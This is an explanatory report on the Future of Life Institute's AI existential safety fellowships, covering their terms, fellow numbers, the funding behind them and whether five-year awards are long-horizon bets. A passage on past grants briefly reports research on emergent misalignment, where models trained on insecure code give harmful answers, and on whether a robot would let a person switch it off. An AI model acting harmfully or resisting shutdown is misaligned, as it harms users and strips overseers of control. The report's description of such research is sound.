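# The Future of Life Institute's AI existential safety fellowships as multi-year bets

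## What are the fellowships, and what do they pay for?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that makes grants and campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Volunteers did most of its work until 2021, when it began to grow into an international organization, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). FLI now works on policy, public communication, grantmaking and a "Futures" program about the good outcomes that technology could bring. It spends the most on grantmaking, which accounted for $8.4 million of its $17.4 million in spending in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

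The fellowships are part of FLI's grantmaking. FLI launched two in 2021, after a large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and named both after him. It added the third in September 2024, according to its website.

- The technical PhD fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with an extension possible, and a living allowance (a stipend) of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada. FLI sets out these terms in *Technical PhD Fellowships*.
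- The technical postdoctoral fellowship comes with $80,000 a year in the same three countries, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*.
- The third fellowship is for PhD students who work on how the United States and China could reduce the risks of AI together. In *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* FLI offers them the same money as the technical PhD students.

All fellows also get a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs, and invitations to events where they can meet other researchers. When FLI announced its new grants program, it also spoke of high school summer programs and college internships, all meant to "bolster the talent pipeline", but the fellowships it went on to offer start at the PhD level. FLI took no applications for any of the fellowships in the fall of 2026.

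### How a PhD and a postdoc work

A PhD is a research degree in which the student spends several years on unsolved problems, publishes the results as papers and writes a thesis. In the US a student can start straight after a bachelor's degree, usually takes courses for the first year or two, and typically needs five or six years to finish in computer science. In Europe most students complete a master's degree first, and the PhD then usually takes three or four years. FLI's five years therefore closely match an American PhD and leave some slack at Oxford or Cambridge. A postdoc is a temporary research job for someone who has a PhD. It usually lasts one to three years, and many people use it as a step towards a professorship or a permanent post in a laboratory.

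The adviser (in Britain, the supervisor) is the professor who takes the student on. Advisers help choose the problem, read drafts, introduce the student to collaborators and judge when the thesis is ready. In American computer science, they often also pay the student's stipend from a research grant they have won, and the subject of that grant limits what the student can work on. A student with outside funding is freer to choose a topic, although the adviser still has to agree to supervise it.

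Judging a five-year award in this field requires two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters define it differently, some by a set of tests and some by whether AI outperforms professionals across nearly all desk jobs, so forecasts with different dates may be compatible. Timelines are estimates of when AGI, or some other decisive capability, will arrive. "Short" timelines here are those of about five years or less, roughly the length of one PhD. FLI funding that began in the fall of 2022 ends in 2027, and funding that began in the fall of 2026 ends in 2031. On its overview page, *Fellowships*, FLI argues that AI safety research "may take decades" and that it is therefore prudent to start now, but this argument doesn't establish whether decades remain before such capabilities arrive.

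### How much money, and for how long

The postdoctoral fellowship lasts three years, provided FLI renews it each year after a satisfactory progress report. FLI's current page does not give the length, but *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) gives these terms for the first winners, and ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* gives them for the most recent round.

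It is harder to establish whether the $10,000 comes every year or only once. FLI now describes it only as "a $10,000 fund". The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, advertised the new fellowships in September 2021, and its *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) lists the research money as $10,000 a year for both PhD students and postdocs. FLI's longer wording for the PhD award also suggests an annual payment. The 2026 call, which Oregon State University reproduced in *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, mentions the fund in a sentence about what "annual funding" will cover.

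Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, ran its own fellowship for PhD students in AI at the time. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) described that fellowship's $10,000 for research expenses as part of the annual support. Open Philanthropy and FLI split the cost of five students equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), which would have been awkward if one paid the research money yearly and the other paid it once. FLI's PhD fellowship therefore probably pays the research money yearly. For the postdoctoral fellowship, the only evidence of yearly payment is the Berkeley notice, because FLI's own sentence applies the word "annual" only to the stipend.

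Over five years, a PhD student would get $250,000 in stipend and research money if the research fund is yearly, or $210,000 if it is a single payment, not counting tuition. A postdoc would get $270,000 or $250,000 over three years. These are maximums. In its longer wording, FLI covers the stipend of the student's own PhD program "up to $40,000", so a student whose university sets a lower stipend may receive less. FLI also adjusts the amount to local conditions outside the US, the UK and Canada.

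Open Philanthropy's accounts give a rough check on the real cost. It expected to spend about $1.84 million over five years on eleven students in its 2022 class. It shared five of them with FLI and paid half the cost of their awards, so the total covered the equivalent of eight and a half full awards, at about $216,000 each. Several of these students were already partway through their degrees, and one was in his fifth year, so a full five years with American tuition should cost more.

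### What counts as AI existential safety research

FLI limits the two Buterin Fellowships to what it calls AI existential safety research. It defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Research qualifies if it analyzes the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which research could lower the risk. Technical research also qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk from highly capable AI to "extremely low levels".

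One of FLI's examples of research that counts is interpretability, the study of how an AI model's inner workings produce its outputs. FLI counts such work to the extent that it helps people analyze whether a system could behave catastrophically in situations unlike those in its training. FLI considers work to stop self-driving cars from colliding valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship. Research that only makes AI systems more competent does not count by itself either.

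Either kind of work can still qualify if the researcher does it as part of a coherent plan to use it to reduce existential risk. Purpose therefore matters more than topic, and a study of how to fool an image classifier could pass or fail depending on whether reviewers believe the plan behind it.

The first class suggests that they read the definition fairly broadly. Stephen Casper, who went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on interpretable and robust AI, fits it easily. Jones described Zhijing Jin's subject as language technology for social good and its connection with the study of cause and effect, which seems much further from the definition. But Open Philanthropy, which paid half of Jin's award, presented her causal methods as a way to make language models more robust and explainable, and so as a contribution to "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system to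 actually pursue the goal its developers trained it for.

FLI applies a separate test to the governance fellowship. It wants research on reducing risk in US-China relations over AI, such as how to ease a race in which countries cut corners on safety, or which institutions could support cooperation. One difficulty it mentions is that arms control may fail for military AI if nobody can tell a military system from a civilian one.

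### From application to award

The fullest account of the rules is *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a call that several fellows posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Applicants for the PhD fellowship had to be graduate students or applying to PhD programs. They could come from any country and choose a university in any country.

Students who had already begun a PhD also had to show in their research statement that the fellowship would let them continue safety research for which they had no other money, or switch into the field. (In September 2021, at the start, the Berkeley notice had described the awards as aimed at people about to begin a PhD, not at existing students.) This requirement is a check on the grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The 2024 call contains no such requirement for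 people who had yet to start, although American departments commonly promise funding along with admission, so it is less clear how much the money changed for those fellows.

Outside academics then read the applications. In the first round, Jones reported, a panel of 25 chose eight PhD students and one postdoc from almost 100 applicants. In *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential ...*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reviewer of a PhD round found most of the applications outstanding. They came mostly from a handful of universities, and so did the winners. Of the 17 technical PhD fellows FLI lists, six are or were at Berkeley, three are at Oxford and two are at Stanford.

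FLI reimburses shortlisted applicants for the fees of applying to up to five PhD programs. In the early rounds it also invited them to an information session about research groups suited to the work, according to Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class who advertised the second round. FLI's last PhD deadline, 21 November 2025, fit this arrangement because it fell in the months when applicants are also applying to universities.

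Before FLI would pay, a university also had to admit the student, and an adviser had to confirm to FLI that he or she would support the student's work on AI existential safety. If a student had several advisers, all of them had to confirm, so Jin, who had four when her fellowship began, would have needed four confirmations. First-year students needed only one willing professor, because some departments have newcomers try several research groups before joining one. A student who later changed adviser needed a new confirmation to keep the fellowship.

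Postdocs need a mentor, normally a professor at the host university, who commits in writing to support their safety research. Under the 2024 rules, the mentor also had to make sure the fellow had office space and was included in the local research community. Harvard University's notice to its own researchers, *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, still lists the written commitment.

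FLI now runs the Buterin Fellowships with another nonprofit, the Beneficial AI Foundation, though it does not say how they divide the work. New Buterin fellows must accept a pledge about later jobs at certain AI companies. After that, FLI supervises fellows lightly. In its 2024 call, FLI asked PhD fellows for a progress report of about one page by 1 July each year to show they were still eligible.

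### How many fellows there have been

In October 2026 FLI listed 26 fellows across the three programs.

| Class | Technical PhD | Technical postdoc | US-China governance PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 5 |

An earlier version of FLI's PhD list placed Yawen Duan under 2023, at Cambridge, as one of three fellows in that class. FLI now lists him under 2026, at Oxford, but still credits him with a 2023 survey paper. According to FLI's profile *Yawen Duan*, he took a master's degree at Cambridge, worked for AI safety organizations and is now a doctoral student at Oxford. He may have postponed the award or won a second one, but FLI gives no reason for the change. Based on the earlier list, the technical PhD classes had 8, 3, 2 and 2 fellows, followed by two new fellows in 2026.

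On either count, the technical PhD program shrank sharply after its first year, three years before FLI stopped taking applications, and never recovered. Even so, FLI described an "expanded" fellowship program in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025). The total number of fellows it was funding may have grown, since the first class still had four years of funding left when the second arrived, but the number of new awards did not.

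Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five of the eight students in the 2022 class, so FLI bore the equivalent of five and a half full awards that year. If FLI paid for later fellows alone, its yearly commitment to new PhD students fell by a half to two thirds, not three quarters. From 2025, the governance fellowship offset part of the drop in the number of new fellows. FLI's list shows no postdoctoral fellows after 2024, although FLI took applications for that program until 5 January 2026.

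The Effective Altruism Forum reviewer concluded that FLI could expand the program without any loss of quality. If that reviewer saw a typical batch of candidates, a shortage of good ones is probably not the cause.

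## Where did the money come from, and what else has it funded?

FLI received Buterin's gift in May 2021 in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. The token's creators had sent Buterin a huge amount of it without his asking, and he gave part of it to FLI. Until then FLI had been a small charity whose revenue had never exceeded $3.3 million in a year and was only $482,000 in 2020, according to tax return figures in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

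### What the gift was worth

FLI values the gift at $665.8 million. Buterin, who criticized FLI's direction in 2026, says that FLI got about $500 million for the tokens and that he had expected only $10 million to $25 million. The two totals are compatible because FLI's is the value of the gift and Buterin's is what the tokens sold for. A few weeks after the gift, FLI announced a $25 million grants program.

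The $665.8 million is the tokens' market value on the day FLI received them, which is how American charities record gifts of property. FLI's 2021 return lists $665,882,523 in noncash gifts, according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*. The size of the gift attracted little notice for almost three years. FLI disclosed it as €603 million in a 2023 European Union transparency filing, and its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, later gave the dollar figure to Politico for *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024).

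Market value here means the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, which comes from trades far smaller than FLI's holding. Someone who sells a large share of a token's supply uses up the best offers and then has to accept lower ones. Other holders may also rush to sell once they notice. Shiba Inu had no business or income behind it to attract buyers as the price fell, so Buterin had good reason to expect the tokens to sell for only a small fraction of their quoted value.

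FLI did far better than that. It reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales in 2021. If the whole loss came from the tokens, and FLI sold all of them that year, the sales brought in about $542 million. That is somewhat more than Buterin's figure, but he gave a round number, and FLI may have sold some of the tokens later at lower prices.

FLI planned to spend the $25 million over several years on AI existential safety grants, starting with the fellowships. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, and two members of its grants staff introduced the program on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The $25 million was about 5 percent of what Buterin says the tokens sold for.

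### Where the money went

The table shows FLI's own accounts from the year of the gift, in millions of dollars. Net assets are what an organization owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Donations received | Grants | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
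| 2025 | not stated | 26.7 | 46.2 | not stated |

FLI began 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. According to FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, it gave away $372.7 million that year and lost $150.8 million on investments. About $90 million of the loss came from assets it sold, and the rest came from assets it still held that had fallen in value.

The loss equals 28 percent of what FLI had at the start of the year. American shares fell by a little under a fifth in 2022, and FLI moved most of its money out during the year, so it probably held something riskier than a broad stock fund. Cryptocurrency is the obvious candidate, since its prices fell much further than share prices. FLI listed $123.9 million of "other assets" on its 2021 return, separately from its cash and securities, but didn't specify what they were.

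Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the Buterin money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to other nonprofits that mainly manage assets, so the $372.7 million in grants is not a measure of charitable spending. He called the arrangement routine for nonprofits with large resources.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which becomes the legal owner of whatever the donor puts in. The donor can recommend grants from the account, and the charity nearly always follows the recommendations. No law sets a deadline for paying out the money. FLI and its sister organizations use the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large California charity that runs many such accounts. FLI gave the foundation $10 million in 2021 for charitable work supporting FLI's mission.

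The largest asset-managing nonprofit that can be identified is the Lightcone Foundation, founded in 2022. FLI gave it $162.6 million in startup funding, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. Lightcone's 2022 tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows the same amount coming from related organizations, including $112.6 million in publicly traded securities. By the end of the year, Lightcone had given $10 million to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and still had $147.7 million. It had no employees. Its four directors were Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who are also four of FLI's five directors.

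FLI gave another $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organization that starts new nonprofits. Together these two grants make up about half of the $372.7 million. It is less clear who received the other $185 million. Lightcone's return lists several other related bodies, including the Beneficial AI Foundation, which now runs the Buterin Fellowships with FLI, and Future of Life Institute Europe, a grantmaking organization in Geneva. Cumming's description suggests that most of the remainder went to one or more of these bodies or into the donor-advised fund.

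Some of the money has since come back to FLI. In 2024 Lightcone gave $21.05 million to FLI and $8.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*. (Kindora dates these grants to 2026, but the first matches FLI's 2024 accounts to the dollar.) FLI's other donors gave a combined $86,620 that year. FLI can ask Lightcone for more when it needs it, so its small balance at the end of 2024 is a poor guide to how much it can spend.

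### Spending since 2023

FLI spent $16.3 million in 2023, $17.4 million in 2024, and $46.2 million in 2025. Grants were $26.7 million of the 2025 total, nearly four times as much as the year before, according to FLI's *Finances*. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and covered the shortfall with money it had set aside.

FLI has reported three different grant totals for 2023: $9.86 million in its earlier statement, $9.20 million in its *Audited Financial Statements*, and $9.45 million on its tax return. The earlier total exceeds the audited one by $657,760, to within a dollar, which is the amount the auditors list separately as "contracts and awards". FLI evidently counted those payments as grants at first and later moved them to another line. The tax return total is exactly $250,000 above the audited figure.

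Judging by the 2024 accounts, the $250,000 in 2023 was probably also money for awards. In 2024 FLI had $1,185,295 in contracts and awards. On its tax return it counted $195,000 of this as grants and described the remaining $990,295 as "grant service contracts". FLI's annual report gives $8.4 million for grantmaking in 2024, compared with an audited total of $7.3 million for grants, because the larger figure includes all the contracts and awards. These differences don't affect FLI's total spending, but a comparison of the fellowships with FLI's grants as a whole needs to use one definition of grants throughout. The audited definition is the narrowest.

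### What the fellowships cost

FLI doesn't publish a total for the fellowships, so these figures are estimates. A technical PhD fellow who completes five years would cost $210,000 before tuition if FLI pays the research fund only once. At that rate, 17 fellows would cost about $3.6 million. If FLI pays the research fund every year, as seems likely, the total is $4.25 million.

Open Philanthropy's half share of five awards saves FLI between $525,000 and $625,000, but tuition would add $1.7 million to $3.4 million for the 17 students if it averaged $20,000 to $40,000 a year. Tuition varies widely between universities, and many American departments charge less once a student has finished taking courses.

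The same method gives about $1 million for the four postdocs and slightly more for the five governance students, before their tuition. All 26 fellows would then cost between $8 million and $11 million from 2022 to 2031. This estimate is probably too high for fellows who finish early or were partway through their degrees when they won the award, and it leaves out the cost of events and staff. Even at the top of the range, the fellowships would take about 2 percent of the $500 million that Buterin says FLI realized.

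Much of that money is not yet due. If every technical PhD fellow used the full term, FLI would pay for 85 years of study, of which 41 remained in the fall of 2026. Stipends for all 17 students in the 2026–27 academic year would come to $680,000, or about 1.5 percent of what FLI spent in 2025, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain why the classes after 2022 were so small.

Actual payments should appear on Form 990, the annual public return that most American charities file with the IRS. A charity must name the American organizations it gives more than $5,000. FLI named twelve for 2024, according to Siviq, and their grants add up exactly to its total for American organizations, so the list is complete. It includes no universities, although FLI had fellows at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

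FLI also gave $125,000 to individuals in the US, which would cover three PhD stipends at most and may have been prize money. It gave $331,550 in Europe, where several fellows study, but did not state a purpose. FLI described one of the twelve American grants, for $365,000, as support for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where some fellows are based, but did not mention fellowships.

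FLI therefore paid for most of the American fellowships some other way in 2024, most likely through the donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation is listed as the giver of grants from such funds, and its public return doesn't show which account each grant came from. The $10 million that FLI sent there in 2021, shortly before it chose the first fellows, would cover most or all of the program's estimated cost. The Beneficial AI Foundation may also have paid for some fellows. In either case, FLI's own returns could properly show almost nothing for the fellowships.

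### What an endowment makes possible

FLI describes Buterin's gift as "unconditional" and calls what remains "funds functioning as an endowment", the accounting term for money that a board has itself chosen to set aside, invest and draw on over many years. In a strict endowment, the donor requires the recipient to preserve the original sum and spend only what it earns. Buterin attached no such condition, so FLI's board can also spend the principal.

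The first class of five-year awards went to eight PhD students, whose stipends alone cost up to $320,000 a year. That would have been two thirds of everything FLI raised in 2020. A charity that relies on yearly donations can promise such a sum only by counting on donors it hasn't yet found or by keeping several years of income in reserve. If donations stop in the third year, the student has to find other funding in the middle of a thesis. An endowment removes most of that risk. It also lets FLI support work that isn't popular with donors, and keep supporting it after public interest has moved elsewhere.

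But because Buterin's gift has no conditions, FLI could end its fellowship program and spend the money on other things. Its board could also spend the fund down quickly if it thinks the next few years matter most. The $372.7 million that FLI gave out in 2022 would last about eight years at the 2025 rate of spending, ignoring investment returns and assuming that all of it could come back to FLI. The endowment is therefore large enough to support every current fellow to the end of their fellowship, but FLI could also exhaust it within a decade.

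### The 2015 and 2018 research grants

FLI funded AI safety research before it received Buterin's money. In January 2015 Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that summer FLI gave about $7 million to 37 projects, most of them at universities, for up to three years each. FLI calls this the world's first academic grant program in AI safety. According to ProPublica, FLI reported only $2.1 million in donations for 2015 and $10.4 million for the four years to 2018, so Musk either paid in installments or paid through another account.

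Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to Musk's funding for the 2015 round. That was most of the $1.9 million it had given FLI by the time the EA Forum published *Future of Life Institute*, which also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FLI's institutional donors.

These projects are now more than a decade old, so they are the best available test of what FLI's research money leads to in the long term. One grant went to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for work on aligning AI systems with human values. In 2016 his student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with Russell and two colleagues, published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which describes a game where a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot does best by watching the person, asking questions and leaving room for correction. In a follow-up paper, the group showed that a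 robot that is unsure what the person wants can have a reason to let the person switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he advises Stephen Casper, one of the first Buterin fellows. Seven years passed between the research grant and a new professor supervising a new student in the field. But FLI can claim only part of the credit. The 2016 paper acknowledges several funders, the US National Science Foundation supported Hadfield-Menell's studies, and Russell was already one of the best-known researchers in AI. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI was many times larger than FLI's.

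FLI has a stronger claim to credit for a much smaller grant. It gave about $49,000 to Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people, and 352 answered. The group repeated the survey in later years, and the 2023 edition drew 2,778 responses. These surveys have become a standard source on what AI researchers expect. AI Impacts was tiny in 2015, so the grant made a real difference to its budget. Still, Grace had started the project before FLI funded it, and other donors supported it both before and after.

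The third case is Owain Evans, then at Oxford. His 2015 grant funded research on how a machine could infer what people want when their behavior is often mistaken or inconsistent, as when someone plans to work but keeps putting it off. FLI funded him again in 2018. Evans now leads a research group in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. This work has little to do with the topic of the 2015 grant. If the grant contributed, it did so by helping Evans stay in a small field that few others would fund. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was also supporting him at the time.

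These cases are among the more successful of 37 grants, so they don't show what a typical grant achieved. FLI's largest award in 2015, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge center for AI policy research led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, after its AI governance researchers had left to form an independent organization. To measure the effect of the whole round, someone would have to compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, and no such comparison appears to exist.

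In the smaller and narrower 2018 round, FLI gave about $2 million to ten projects on AGI safety. They ranged from mathematical models of how an extremely capable system would behave to studies of whether competing developers would keep to a safety agreement. FLI's total spending fell from $3 million in 2018, the highest of any year before Buterin's gift, to $1.3 million in 2019 and less than half a million in 2020. A student who started a PhD in 2018 counting on FLI's money would have seen FLI's spending fall by more than four fifths within two years.

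### The other grants since 2021

With the new money, FLI funded a wider range of subjects and made more kinds of grant. The table lists its main grants, old and new, in order of how long the support lasts, shortest first, though lengths vary within each row.

| Grant | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Small research awards and contests | Months | Papers and creative work on a set question |
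| Institutional grants since 2021 | Often a year at a time | Policy work, training, nuclear risk, biodiversity |
| Research rounds of 2015 and 2018 | Up to about three years | Academic projects on beneficial and safe AI |
| Buterin PhD Fellowships | Five years | Training in AI existential safety research |
| Future of Life Foundation | No fixed end | Starting new organizations |

In 2021 FLI gave $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation, a related nonprofit that builds tools to help readers compare news coverage, and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. Its *2022 Grants* list includes the Foresight Institute, for a project on hopeful visions of the future, and the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trains graduate students to work on AI policy.

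The AI Policy Hub appears again in FLI's *2023 Grants*, along with the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago. The laboratory used its grant to interest students and professors in existential risk through undergraduate courses, a summer research fellowship and a postdoctoral fellowship. It hoped to eventually offer an undergraduate minor. Like the Buterin Fellowships, both programs train people, but they reach more students, at an earlier stage and for a shorter time.

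FLI's 2024 grants were mostly for institutions and policy. The largest, $2.47 million, went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passed it on to several projects, including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Tarbell, which supports journalists who cover AI. FLI gave $1.5 million to a new international association for safe and ethical AI, and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects global risks. Part of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation grant and a separate grant of $620,000 supported university research on the consequences of nuclear war. FLI also gave $169,000 to a biodiversity conservation organization.

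Among its shorter commitments, FLI paid $15,000 each to two American groups for research on designing global institutions to govern AI, and $10,000 to a winner of a contest for creative work explaining superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It also announced up to $4 million that year for projects to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands.

FLI can also buy technical work directly. Its highest-paid contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research and development on securing the hardware that runs AI, according to Siviq. That is about as much as seven full PhD awards, excluding tuition. A contract like this pays people who already have the skills, so the funder can expect results before it ends, but it doesn't add new researchers to the field the way a PhD does.

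The Future of Life Foundation is the largest of these commitments. It received $25 million from FLI in a single transfer in 2022, as much as FLI had announced the year before for its entire multi-year grants program. It spent nothing in its first year, according to Siviq, and planned to begin work in 2023. Aguirre replaced Tegmark as its president in October 2022. Bordelon reported that the foundation had publicly said it would start three to five new organizations a year. A new organization can hire experienced people and begin work within months, while a new PhD student is four or five years from finishing.

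## Is a five-year fellowship a long-horizon bet?

A five-year fellowship is partly a long-horizon bet. FLI commits to a PhD student for five years, but the benefits range from papers in the first year or two to students the fellow may train more than a decade later.

A long-horizon bet is spending whose expected benefit comes mostly many years after the funder commits the money. People also use the phrase for grants that run for a long time, grants a funder can't easily get out of, and projects that are worth nothing until a final breakthrough. A grant can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a charity that signs a five-year lease for a food bank makes a long commitment but helps people from the first week, while one that plants an oak forest pays once but doesn't see the benefit for decades.

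### Four separate properties

| Property | PhD fellowship | Postdoctoral fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| How long FLI is committed | Five years, with an extension possible | Up to three years, one year at a time |
| How long until benefits arrive | A year or two for papers, about five years for a career, ten or more for the fellow's own students | Months for papers, up to three years for the next job |
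| Whether FLI can stop or redirect the money | Easily for new awards, with difficulty for existing ones | Each year, at renewal |
| Whether success depends on one late result | Mostly no | No |

FLI's commitment to PhD students has barely changed since the launch. CoinDesk (2021) reported the same length, stipend and possible extension that FLI offered in its last round. FLI decides each year whether to renew a postdoc's award, so it never firmly commits to a postdoc for much more than a year.

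FLI can stop making new awards at any time, as it did in 2026. Ending an existing award is harder, since later applicants would have less reason to trust a five-year offer if FLI cut off a student because its own priorities had changed. FLI does pay year by year, so if a student leaves after two years, three fifths of the stipend money is unspent.

Fellows have more freedom to change direction than FLI does. A student who started in the fall of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made language models the center of the field, could switch to studying them without applying for a new grant. The work only had to remain AI existential safety research and have an adviser's support. Switching would have been harder under a grant for a fixed project.

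The last property matters for something like a new drug, which earns nothing if it fails its final trial. A PhD student, by contrast, publishes along the way, and a computer science thesis often consists largely of papers that are already out. A student who never finishes can't get most academic jobs, but AI companies and nonprofits hire researchers without doctorates.

Of the four properties, only the time until benefits arrive decides whether the fellowship fits the definition of a long-horizon bet.

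### Three streams of benefit

Research that fellows produce while FLI is still paying them is in-training output, not a long-horizon benefit. Computer scientists usually post a paper online as soon as they finish it, and the main conferences decide within a few months whether to accept it. Members of FLI's first class, whose funding began in the fall of 2022, had safety papers out by the following summer. But the first year or two of an American PhD is usually the least productive, because students are taking courses and learning how to do research.

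A fellow's career after the degree or appointment ends is the clearest long-horizon part of the fellowship. For a student who started in the fall of 2026 and uses all five years, that career begins in 2031 and could last 30 years or more.

Useful work can begin much sooner if the funder picks someone already partway through a degree, as Open Philanthropy's fellowship for AI students often did. Dan Hendrycks was in the second year of his PhD when he joined its 2020 class, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class*. That year he and his colleagues released a test of general knowledge that became a standard way to compare language models. In 2022 he finished his degree and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Collin Burns was about to start at Berkeley when he joined the 2021 class, and by 2023 he was doing safety research at OpenAI.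 Both were unusually successful and might have done the same work with other funding, but their examples show that fellows can produce useful work well before five years have passed.

Fellows can also bring other people into the field, sometimes early on. PhD students often supervise undergraduates and newer students, and fellows can find collaborators at FLI's events. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, written by fellows to advertise that year's round, describes the program's main purpose as nurturing a cohort of researchers. FLI says it offers the fellowships in pursuit of a thriving research community in AI existential safety.

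The slower kind of growth comes from fellows who become professors. A student who finishes in 2031 and spends a year or two as a postdoc could take on a first PhD student in about 2033, who would finish in about 2038. It can go faster. Zhijing Jin, from the first class, is already an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, and FLI lists papers from her research group among the program's results.

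Measured by years of work alone, a PhD fellowship is a long-horizon bet, because it funds five years of research and may lead to thirty more. But the later years count only if the fellow stays in the field and human researchers can still affect the outcome by then. A postdoctoral fellowship can lead to the same kinds of results, but the first papers and the next job come sooner because FLI is funding someone who can already do independent research.

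### When early effort is worth more

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more when done early. His main argument for waiting, which he called "nearsightedness", was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

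Education is more useful early, because people who learn a skill sooner have more years to use it. Recruiting people into a field is also more useful early, because they can recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, but he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He also wanted people to work out early whether the effort was heading in the wrong direction, because correcting course helps more the sooner it happens.

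Another argument for doing some specific research early is that some problems have to be solved in order, just as a skyscraper has to be built floor by floor, so adding people at the end doesn't help much. Ord called this "serial depth" and was less certain of it than of his other points. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

A PhD fellowship trains people and may produce future supervisors, which Ord would do early, but it also pays for papers on specific problems, which he would leave until later. By his 2014 reasoning, the papers were the least valuable benefit to buy early, even though they arrive first. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers. Students who work on AI safety at Berkeley or Oxford may well help give it that standing.

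The balance depends on how far away the danger is. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 20 percent a year becomes almost a hundred times larger in 25 years, but only two and a half times larger in five. A short timeline removes most of the advantage of growth, but also much of the nearsightedness, because researchers can study systems that are closer to the dangerous ones. Ord's argument supports PhD fellowships mainly for the fellows' careers and students if AGI is decades away, and mainly for their papers if it is close.

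In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters for individual choices, and even more for the mix of work people take on together.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by the research group Forethought, argues that work aimed at an early arrival of AGI also builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AGI comes later. But it argues that some of the work suited to a later arrival loses value if people postpone it. One of its examples is building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time. If the same is true of research on US-China cooperation, FLI's governance fellowship is a longer bet than its technical PhD fellowship, even though the money and the term are the same.

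### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the choice between spending now and saving. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influencing AI development, for example through legislation or personal contacts at AI companies. The rest of the money earns a return.

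Research and influence are stocks, meaning amounts that build up and wear away over time. The research stock includes technical knowledge, safe AI models and skilled safety researchers, so a trained fellow would be part of it. With Cook's own estimates filled in, the stocks change each year as follows:

- Money: return on savings − research spending − influence spending
- Research: (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × existing research
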